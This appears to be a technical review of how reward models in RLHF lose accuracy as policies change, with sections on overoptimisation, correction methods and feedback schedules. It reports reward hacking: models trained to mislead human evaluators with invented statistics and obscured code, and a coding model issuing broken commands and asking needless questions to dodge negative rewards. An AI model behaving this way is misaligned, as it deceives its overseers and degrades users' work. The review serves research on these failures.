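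This causes problems for a reward model fitted to marks from many rounds. Praise for a clumsy early attempt stays in the data even after the agent has improved so much that people would mark the same attempt down. People may also stop praising an action once the agent performs it reliably. When this happened in one of the researchers' robot tests, an older algorithm that treated each mark as a fixed value for the action could unlearn the behaviour.

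The COACH algorithm treats each piece of human feedback as a judgement of the agent's current policy. Positive feedback makes the recent action more likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Its developers used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot. COACH works when a person gives feedback as the agent learns, but it does not make feedback on an older policy usable for training the current one.

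Pairwise preferences may be less affected by this problem. Someone who judges two attempts in the same session probably expects the same of both, so V cancels out: (Q(a) − V) − (Q(b) − V) = Q(a) − Q(b). The experiment did not test this because the workers rated only single steps.

### Experts who change what they do

Experts can also change how they do a task. Someone who has been wiping a whiteboard in straight lines may decide that a zigzag works better. Their new corrections then contradict their old demonstrations, although both were right at the time.

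An agent's own uncertainty may not reveal that the expert's preferences have changed. EnsembleDAgger, for example, trains several policies on the same data and requests help when their actions differ. If the policies have all learned to wipe in straight lines, their actions can match even though the expert now wants something else.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the expert's latest answers to measure uncertainty. Its method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action the robot predicts and counts a miss when the expert's action falls outside it. With a target miss rate of 10%, each miss widens the interval by 0.9 units and each hit narrows it by 0.1, so the width stays steady on average when one action in ten is a miss. If the expert changes approach, misses become common, the interval widens, and the robot asks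 for help more often.

In a simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to the place the expert wanted. Partway through 15 rounds, the expert switched to a different place. The share of time steps in which the expert intervened rose immediately from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The miscoverage rate, which is how often the expert's action fell outside the robot's interval, peaked at 40% and settled at about 20% with ConformalDAgger, while with EnsembleDAgger it peaked at 100% and settled at about 40%. ConformalDAgger's policy also adapted to the new place faster.

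The researchers then had a person switch from straight to zigzag wiping while teaching a real robot arm. After the switch, ConformalDAgger queried the person more than EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger did, and its retrained policy produced a clearer zigzag.

In the simulation, ConformalDAgger asked for more labels and kept only the latest 300, whereas DAgger keeps them all. Dropping old labels makes sense if the expert has found a better method, but it replaces good labels with bad ones if the expert is tired or careless. ConformalDAgger detects that the expert and the robot disagree, but it cannot tell which of them is right. The simulated expert always gave the best action for its current goal, so the experiment did not test what happens when the expert gets worse.

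### Behaviour that is too hard to judge

All these methods rely on people recognising mistakes, which becomes difficult when the work takes a long time to check. Training an agent to win approval may then teach it to make errors that people miss.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the first, a language model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and they could run their own tests.

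The researchers could check these judgements. Several people without a time limit had established the right answers to the questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

The models started as imitation-trained policies and were then trained with reinforcement learning. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar answers and the other to general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

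| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved more outputs, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases, but the models' answers and programs were hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' error rate was higher than the 50% they would have had by guessing.

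Lack of effort does not explain the increase in errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs it wrote after training (558 seconds, against 540 before). Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the model's output after training.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The model's programs also became harder to read. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests the students wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first.

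Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy for the models to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three settings, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

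The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does. They may still describe what happens when severe overoptimisation leads a policy to exploit a badly flawed reward. Consistent with this, wrong answers from models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for actual correctness misled evaluators far less often.

The remedies for robots do not help much if people cannot see that an output is wrong. An evaluator convinced by a false argument has no reason to take over, and one shown a convincing but mistaken plan will approve it.

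### Too few corrections and wrong corrections

More corrections can make up for random errors. In a simulation by Laskey and colleagues, an expert whose labels were random 30% of the time taught an agent to cross a grid. With a flexible model and enough data, the agent learned to do as well as the expert, because the random labels pointed in different directions and cancelled out.

Errors that people share do not cancel out. Suppose several people judge an output independently and the majority decides. If each is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 22% of the time with three judges and 8% with eleven. But if a wrong answer fools each judge 65.1% of the time, the highest rate Wen and colleagues measured with the task-specific reward model, the majority approves it 72% of the time with three judges and 85% with eleven, so adding judges makes the result worse.

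Slowing the agent's training mainly helps when there are too few corrections, because people can judge more of what the current policy does before it changes again. It may also make their judgments more consistent, since the agent's behaviour changes less between batches. But slower training doesn't let someone labelling a video feel the controls, or help a driver react sooner.

Slower training can reduce wrong judgements if people use the extra time to check each output more carefully. People without a time limit supplied the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' questions, so the questions were within human ability. The researchers did not test how much longer than three minutes their evaluators would have needed. If people instead make more judgements at the same speed, the errors they share remain.

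The reward model's loss may not reveal these errors, because the model can predict mistaken judgements as accurately as correct ones. If 41.0% of people approve a wrong answer, the best possible prediction is a 0.41 probability of approval, which gives an average loss of 0.677. If training makes the answer more convincing and 65.1% approve it, the best possible loss falls to 0.647, even though more people are now wrong.

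## Why a reward model loses accuracy as the agent changes

A reward model fitted to one policy's outputs can be inaccurate on a later policy's outputs, even if people judge every output correctly. Because the policy is trained on the reward model's scores, outputs that the model scores too highly also become more common.

### Fitting the reward model to the first policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as a problem of distribution shift. Let π₁ be the imitation-trained policy whose answers people compared, and let πᵢ be the policy after some reinforcement learning. A reward model R then has two losses:

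L₁(R) = average of −log sigmoid(R(chosen) − R(rejected)) over pairs of answers from π₁

Lᵢ(R) = average of −log sigmoid(R(chosen) − R(rejected)) over pairs of answers from πᵢ

Developers minimise L₁ because they only have labels for π₁'s answers. Further training depends on Lᵢ, because the reward model now scores answers from πᵢ. If R° is the model with the lowest L₁ and R* is the model with the lowest Lᵢ, then

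Lᵢ(R°) ≥ Lᵢ(R*).

The two sides are typically equal only at the first update, when πᵢ is still π₁.

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only add a fixed number of points per word. The first policy nearly always writes either 50 or 150 words, and people prefer the longer answer 88% of the time. The reward model can match this by adding 2 points per 100 words, which gives the lowest possible loss on these pairs, 0.37. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers longer. Once the policy writes 250 or 350 words, people prefer the shorter answer 88% of the time, but the model still predicts an 88% chance that they prefer the longer one. Its loss is now 1.89, higher than the 0.69 it would get by giving each answer a 50% chance.

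More comparisons from the first policy would not help, because the model already fits them and no straight line fits both ranges. A more flexible model could represent the peak at 200 words. Language models give every possible answer some probability, so unlimited data from π₁ would include enough long answers for this model to learn where the peak is. But real reward models generally can't represent human judgement exactly. Ackermann and colleagues therefore conclude that the usual method may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training. With limited data, even a flexible model can fail, because the dataset may lack the answers it needs.

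### Frozen reward models in Atari games

This problem appeared in early experiments with learned rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons between clips one to two seconds long to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. In one variation, they collected them only at the beginning, and the agents did poorly.

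In the tennis-like game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The labels in this test came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score, so human error cannot explain the result. Christiano and colleagues attributed it to the agent's situations changing as it learned, when the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player rarely scores, so the early clips probably contained much more information about losing points than about winning them.

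In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) started their agents with imitation learning, then trained them further in repeated feedback rounds. A full run used 6,800 labels, 500 of them from before reinforcement learning began.

In a separate test, researchers froze the fully trained reward model from their best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's score kept rising while the actual game score collapsed, a result that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces. The reward model had learned from a whole training run, not just a beginner's play, but the new agent still found behaviour that the model overrated, and nothing could correct it without new feedback.

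Christiano and colleagues did not use a KL penalty, which many developers of language models use to keep the model near a reference policy. This may have contributed to the 2017 failure, because a penalty might have kept the agent in situations that the reward model could score accurately. But their agents began with random play, and an agent that stays close to random play cannot learn Pong. A KL penalty makes more sense when the agent starts from a competent imitation-trained policy. Larger reward models might also generalise better, which would let developers collect feedback less often.

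### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring this effect with people would require a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised language models against the proxy and tracked the gold score.

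The experiments used two kinds of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's network unchanged: the policy generates n answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score:

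- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)
- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that benefit as the policy moves away from its starting point.

In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the peak is at d = 4.5, or about 20 nats. The gold score falls back to zero at d = 12.2, or about 148 nats. Past that point the policy is worse than the imitation-trained one, even though the reward model scores it higher.

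The researchers chose the formulas by trying different shapes, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a divergence of about 6 nats), and it remained accurate when they tested it on new results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Policies with the same divergence can have undergone very different amounts of optimisation. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement. Without a KL penalty, the divergence under reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew about in proportion to the number of steps.

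Random errors in the reward model would not by themselves explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of proxy score then brings an expected gain in quality of

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the variances are equal, half of each apparent gain is real. The policy improves more slowly than its score but never gets worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution, where the link between proxy and gold scores weakens. They did not test this explanation separately.

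Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fits the suggestion that they generalise better. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence.

In experiments with a KL penalty, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. On this evidence, a penalty in 2017 might have stopped an agent before its behaviour got worse, but it would not have made the reward model more accurate at a given distance.

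The setup defines the gold model's judgements as correct, so it leaves out human mistakes. Reward models may also share errors with one another that people do not make.

Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which adjust the policy's probabilities using preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits the results of these algorithms when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

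### When the feedback loses its variety

Refitting the reward model to the agent's new outputs can also make the model's errors accumulate and become hard to correct. This can happen because, as Casper and colleagues point out, features with overestimated rewards gradually become more common in the feedback data, while features with underestimated rewards disappear from it.

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers admit uncertainty. People like these answers, but the reward model scores them too low, and each feedback round halves the odds that an answer admits uncertainty. At first, about 320 of every 1,000 random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so people have many chances to show which kind they prefer. After five rounds, only about 15 pairs do, and after ten, fewer than one does on average. If the policy trains for a long time between rounds, most of this decline can happen before people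 have judged enough pairs to correct the error.

Comparisons may stop showing that the reward model overrates a feature, such as a confident tone, even though the feature is still easy to see. Once every answer sounds confident, both answers in a pair get the same extra points. These points cancel out in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the loss doesn't train the reward model to remove them. People may dislike the tone of both answers, but they still have to choose one, so their choice doesn't record the dislike.

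Keeping old comparisons helps, because they contain features that the current policy no longer produces. Ibarz and colleagues' program stored every labelled pair for reuse. But old pairs may provide little information about how a feature works in new kinds of answers. Admitting uncertainty about a simple fact, for instance, is different from admitting it in a long technical argument.

Casper and colleagues think better methods can solve this problem. Training that preserves variety should slow the loss of evidence. Pu and colleagues used a small KL penalty that kept their software agents' behaviour from narrowing. Such a penalty might also help here, although their work did not use a learned reward model.

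### Giving old comparisons new weights

Ackermann and colleagues propose a repair that needs no new human labels. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, refits the reward model to the original comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

w = πᵢ(chosen) · πᵢ(rejected) / (π₁(chosen) · π₁(rejected)),

where πᵢ(chosen) is the current policy's probability of writing the chosen answer, and likewise for the other terms. If the current policy is twice as likely as the first policy to write each answer, the pair counts four times as much. If it is half as likely to write each one, the pair counts a quarter as much.

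Averaging w · (−log sigmoid(R(chosen) − R(rejected))) over pairs from π₁ gives exactly Lᵢ. In the answer-length example, the few pairs of long answers in the original data would get large weights, and the model would learn that people prefer the shorter of two long answers.

The formula assumes that people make the same choice between two answers whichever policy wrote them. This may not hold if their standards rise as the agent improves, as they did in MacGlashan and colleagues' dog-training experiment.

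The method also needs enough data. Let R̃ be the reward model fitted to N weighted comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Lᵢ(R̃) − Lᵢ(R*) ≤ 4W · C_N + W · B · √((2/N) · ln(2/δ)).

Here W is the largest possible weight and B is the largest possible loss on one pair. C_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well this type of model can fit random labels on N examples. For typical models C_N shrinks towards zero as N grows, so with unlimited data the weighted fit becomes as good as the best available model for the current policy. But both terms are multiplied by W, and if W is ten times as large, keeping the second term the same size requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

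Weights can become very large because probabilities multiply across tokens. If the new policy makes every token in two 50-token answers 1.1 times as likely, the pair's weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. A few pairs can then dominate the average, and the fitted model depends heavily on which pairs are in the dataset.

The first test of the correction used a simple problem in which the agent chose a point on a plane and the reward had many peaks. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, so it could not represent the whole reward surface. With ordinary training, the true reward rose and then fell. With weighted refits after every 200,000 samples, the agent came close to the best possible reward in three stages.

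For language models, they reduced the variation by raising the weights to the power 0.001 and comparing the new policy with a mixture of the two policies. They refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. After each refit, they also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the imitation-trained one, since the reward model should now be more accurate there. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels and judged how often the policy's answers beat the reference answers:

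| Task and policy | Imitation-trained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

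The gains were large for summaries and smaller for chat. The first row averages three runs, while each of the others comes from a single run. The biggest gain, with Pythia 2.8B, may partly reflect a poor ordinary run, because a direct alignment algorithm reached 64.8% in the same setting. In another test, with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the correction raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

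It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the weights. A weight of 13,800 raised to the power 0.001 becomes 1.01, so the weighted training is very close to ordinary training. In separate runs on summaries, ordinary reinforcement learning won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the KL penalty's reference point without changing the reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. Loosening the original KL penalty also improved ordinary reinforcement learning, but it still did less well than the full method. The simple test on the plane used the weights at full strength, so it supports the theory more directly than the language experiments do.

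### Adapting to unlabelled outputs

Other methods use the current policy's unlabelled outputs. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reward model gradually loses its ability to tell new answers apart. The paper's method trains the reward model to separate new answers more clearly while preserving the original human preferences. But a reward model can give two answers very different scores and still rank them in the wrong order.

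DIAL, which Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, introduced, tries to make old and new data look alike to the part of the network that gives the score. One part of the network, the critic, learns to tell labelled "source" texts from unlabelled "target" texts. The rest learns internal representations that make this difficult, while also predicting the human preferences on the source texts. Wu and Choudhury prove that

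target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · D,

where error is the average probability that the model assigns to the wrong choice. D is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move the source examples to turn them into the target examples. K limits how sharply the reward can change between nearby examples.

DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the researchers transferred preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese. With only ten labelled safety examples, it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. It helped less with a harder shift, from short arguments to full student essays, where the correlation between the model's scores and the essays' ratings rose from 0.516 to 0.577. A model trained on labelled essays reached 0.857. All these tests used fixed datasets, so they do not show how well DIAL would work with a policy that keeps changing.

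*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method to adapt the reward model as the policy changes. R2M gives the reward model both the text and the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers its network computes while processing an answer. After each policy update, the training program makes new preference pairs from the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. It then updates only a small part of the reward model, which limits the computation needed.

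On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, R2M raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 30.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 38.2%. On summaries, it raised another model's win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the Llama model's win rate to 26.4%, so the hidden states contributed useful information.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of test comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in one setup and 78.6% in another. This gain is encouraging, but the test does not measure accuracy on the changed policy's outputs. The new preference pairs also carry over the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model scores a misleading answer highest and an honest one lowest, the next update trains it to prefer the misleading answer more strongly.

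### Behaviour that nobody has judged

Without new human judgements, a correction to the reward model can only make better use of existing ones. Weighting old comparisons works only if the original policy produced something similar to the new behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues' dataset had 278,496 pairs, or about 557,000 answers. If the original policy shows a certain behaviour once in a million answers, there is a 57% chance that a dataset of this size contains no example of it. If the dataset contains one example, the correction has only one human judgement of that behaviour to use, however common the behaviour has become.

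Unlabelled outputs can show that the agent's behaviour has changed, but not whether people approve of the change. In the answer-length example, a collection of 300-word answers does not show that people would have preferred 200 words. Casper and colleagues note that overoptimisation is hard to detect without labelled examples from the region the policy is exploring. As with the robot that learned to wiggle an Ethernet plug, someone has to watch the new behaviour, so the reward model's accuracy depends on how quickly people can judge that behaviour.

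## Collecting human feedback at the pace of training

How often developers can run a feedback round depends on how many judgements each refit of the reward model needs and how fast people can supply them.

### A feedback round in DeepMind's Playhouse

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took an imitation-trained agent through a full feedback round. The agent controlled a figure in the Playhouse, a simulated home full of toys and furniture. In each five-minute episode, a person called the setter gave it instructions and asked it questions, and it responded by moving, handling objects and typing. The round worked as follows:

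1. Pairs of people played together, one as the setter and the other carrying out the tasks. The researchers cloned an agent from these recordings.
2. People played the setter with the cloned agent. In some episodes, a second person watched and took over when the agent was failing.
3. Raters went through the recordings and marked moments when the agent made progress or went wrong.
4. The researchers fitted a reward model to the marks.
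5. They trained the cloned agent further by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, while continuing to train it on the human recordings.

If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, raters would mark picking up the duck as progress and wandering into another room as a mistake. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. At five minutes per episode, that is more than 30,000 hours of play. Most episodes had only one rater.

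The raters did not compare whole episodes, because two episodes with different rooms and instructions have too little in common. The reward model instead learned to compare moments within an episode. Let U(t) be its score for everything that has happened up to moment t. If raters made only good marks between an earlier moment s and a later moment t, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(U(t) − U(s)).

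If there are only bad marks between moments s and t, U(s) and U(t) swap places. Training skips pairs of moments with both good and bad marks between them. This method uses the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to moments instead of answers.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in U. If picking up the duck raises U from 1.0 to 1.5, the agent receives 0.5, and it loses the same amount if dropping the duck lowers U back to 1.0.

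The agent also needed someone to give it instructions during reinforcement learning. The researchers recreated the starting conditions of old episodes and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. This let it practise without a person present, but the replayed setter could not react to what the agent did or answer questions, such as which of two balls to pick up.

In live tests afterwards, people gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions per episode and judged whether it succeeded. The retrained agent succeeded 89% of the time, which was significantly more often than the cloned agent and about 93% as often as people in the same role. On an automatic test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the cloned agent. More cloning would not have closed this gap, because the cloned agent had already stopped improving on that test.

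### Two rounds of tower building

The researchers then ran two rounds on a single task, tower building. In the first, people asked the cloned agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, and the researchers used raters' marks on these episodes to train a reward model and a new agent. In the second, people gave that new agent similar instructions in another 66,000 episodes. The researchers refitted the reward model on the old and new marks together and trained another agent, starting again from the cloned one.

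DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports success rates of 28% for the cloned agent, 57% for the first retrained agent, 72% for the second and 61% for human players. These figures come from people judging recordings of a fixed set of scenarios, not from live play.

The second round used more episodes than the first but gained 15 points, about half as much. It is unclear how much of this gain came from judging the newer agent, because the second reward model also had more than twice as much data.

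Abramson and colleagues call such reward models "local", meaning their scores are useful only near the current policy. So once reinforcement learning has taught the agent to build higher towers, people must mark its new attempts before the reward model can reliably guide further training.

### Weekly and monthly rounds for language models

Language model developers have mostly collected human feedback in rounds of a week or more. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes roughly weekly updates. Crowdworkers compared answers from the best current policy, and the researchers added these comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, the researchers collected answers from several versions of the policy at once.

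They also tested whether fresh comparisons help when the total number stays the same. They trained two policies, each with a reward model that had learned from about 44,000 comparisons. For the first policy, these were mostly between early models' answers. For the second, they included about 15,000 from the first set, 15,000 between answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 between answers from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

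Better answers were harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice in 74% of pairs from the early models, 70% of pairs of selected answers and 67% of pairs from the later policies. *Llama 2* reports a similar effect in Meta's helpfulness model, which was right 80.7% of the time when labellers found one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. If a policy's answers become more alike as it improves, later rounds may need more labels to reach the same accuracy.

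Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, averaging about 14,500 comparisons a day, and used them to train five successive versions of the policy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of collection and training for the next generation, with harder prompts as the models improved. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches to adjust the policy directly from preferences.

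Commercial arrangements also affect how quickly developers get feedback. According to Lambert, labelling companies typically deliver data under contract in weekly batches for about six weeks, and developers may have to book specialist labellers weeks ahead. Developers use the first batches partly to improve the labelling instructions, and often discard much of that data. If the training software is not ready when a batch arrives, the policy may have changed by the time anyone can use the labels.

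Some faults in the reward model need correcting before the next large batch of comparisons, so developers can also collect small batches aimed at specific faults. When a policy learns a trick that the reward model overrates, they pair answers from before and after it learned the trick and add these pairs to the reward model's training data. A few dozen pairs can be enough to correct that fault, but this method only works for tricks that someone has noticed. The large batches compare answers from many stages of training and improve the reward model more generally.

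In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe training the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. A reward model fitted to comparisons up to 23 September 2024 predicted the labellers' choice 72.5% of the time on its newest batch. On the next batch, dated 18 October, its accuracy was 57.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Refitting with the October batch raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1%, but the refitted model scored only 55.7% on November's.

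A change in the policy may not explain the whole drop, because users' conversations also changed from month to month. In another test, Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and a second copy on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Among users who engaged at all, those with the first copy engaged 10.6% more. Recent prompts can therefore help even when the reward model is the same.

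Monthly refits did not prevent overoptimisation. The reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor in 70.7% of tests on user conversations, but in only 43.7% of tests on internal ones. When Meta released the twelfth version to some users, those who engaged with it did so 2.9% less than those who engaged with the previous version. Nie and colleagues then capped the reward model's win rate for new versions at 65%. All these tests measured engagement, so they do not show whether longer conversations were good for users.

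Even a cycle of a few hours may be too slow to prevent such problems. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its coding model in each five-hour cycle. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the model still learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

### Overoptimisation over several rounds

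*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how much repeated rounds of feedback help. A large "gold" reward model stood in for the human judges, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model chose one from each pair. The researchers fitted a smaller reward model to these choices and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

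Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the imitation-trained one. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. Most methods improved little after the third round.

Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Because this also gave the model up to four times as many comparisons, the researchers tried two methods that kept the number constant. One used only the latest comparisons, and the other used a sample from every round. Both did much better than a single round, so the benefit of multiple rounds did not come only from having more data.

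Restarting every round from the imitation-trained policy, as the Playhouse researchers did, was the most reliable approach. Continuing from the previous round's policy carried over its faults and its distance from the imitation-trained policy, and answers became less varied. With this second approach, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a blend of earlier policies produced steady improvement but could not correct runs that had already gone badly wrong.

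Restarting discards useful changes along with harmful ones, so the policy has to relearn the useful ones from the new reward model. This limits how much the policy can gain over many rounds. Restarting also takes more computing time and doesn't suit an agent meant to keep learning while people use it. With a larger reward model, the blended starting point became more competitive, so not restarting may be less of a disadvantage in larger systems than in these experiments.

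### Feedback after every 64 choices

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested much shorter rounds. They trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 choices between pairs of answers, collected in batches of 64. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fitted to real human choices, simulated the people. The researchers compared four methods:

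- **Offline:** The starting policy writes all the answers. The program fits the reward model once and then trains the policy.
- **Periodic:** After every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, the program fits a new reward model to all the choices so far and trains a new policy from the starting one. The new policy writes the next set of answers.
- **Online:** The program adjusts both the reward model and the policy after every batch, so the next 64 choices are between answers from the updated policy.
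- **Information-directed:** The program updates both models online and also selects the pairs of answers that should be most informative.

The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model then predict which answer in each possible pair a person would choose, and the program selects the pair on which their predictions vary most. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The program favored comparing "positive" with "Neutral" because a person's choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would have provided almost no information.

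All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The information-directed method did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the result that offline training reached with 200,000, and it did so before the periodic method had made its first refresh. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million choices would match a billion offline ones, but this is far beyond the range they tested.

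Periodic training reportedly improves as the period gets shorter, but each refresh requires retraining both models. With 200,000 choices, the periodic method refreshes the models about eight times, while the online method makes 3,125 smaller updates. The experiment tested only one period, so it does not show how much refreshing every 200 or 100 batches would help.

Frequent updates can also make training collapse. The basic method strengthens or weakens each answer in proportion to p − 1/2, where p is the predicted probability that it beats the other answer in the pair. If p is 0.7 for one answer, the two signals are 0.2 and −0.2. The researchers added a small constant to both signals, which they call an affirmative nudge. A nudge of 0.01 would change them to 0.21 and −0.19. This prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

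The savings in labels would probably be smaller with real people. The simulated judge answered immediately and always applied the same standards. It also scored the final policies, so if it wrongly preferred a certain kind of answer, a policy would score higher for producing more of them. With people providing 5,000 labels a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, each batch of 64 would take about 18 minutes. Training would have to pause that long between updates or continue on older judgements.

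### How labelling speed limits the policy

A simple calculation shows how the supply of labels could limit the speed of training. Suppose a reward model stays usable until the policy has moved d nats from the one that people judged. If a refresh needs n new labels and people supply r labels a day, each refresh takes n/r days. The policy can then move on average

d / (n/r) = d · r/n nats a day.

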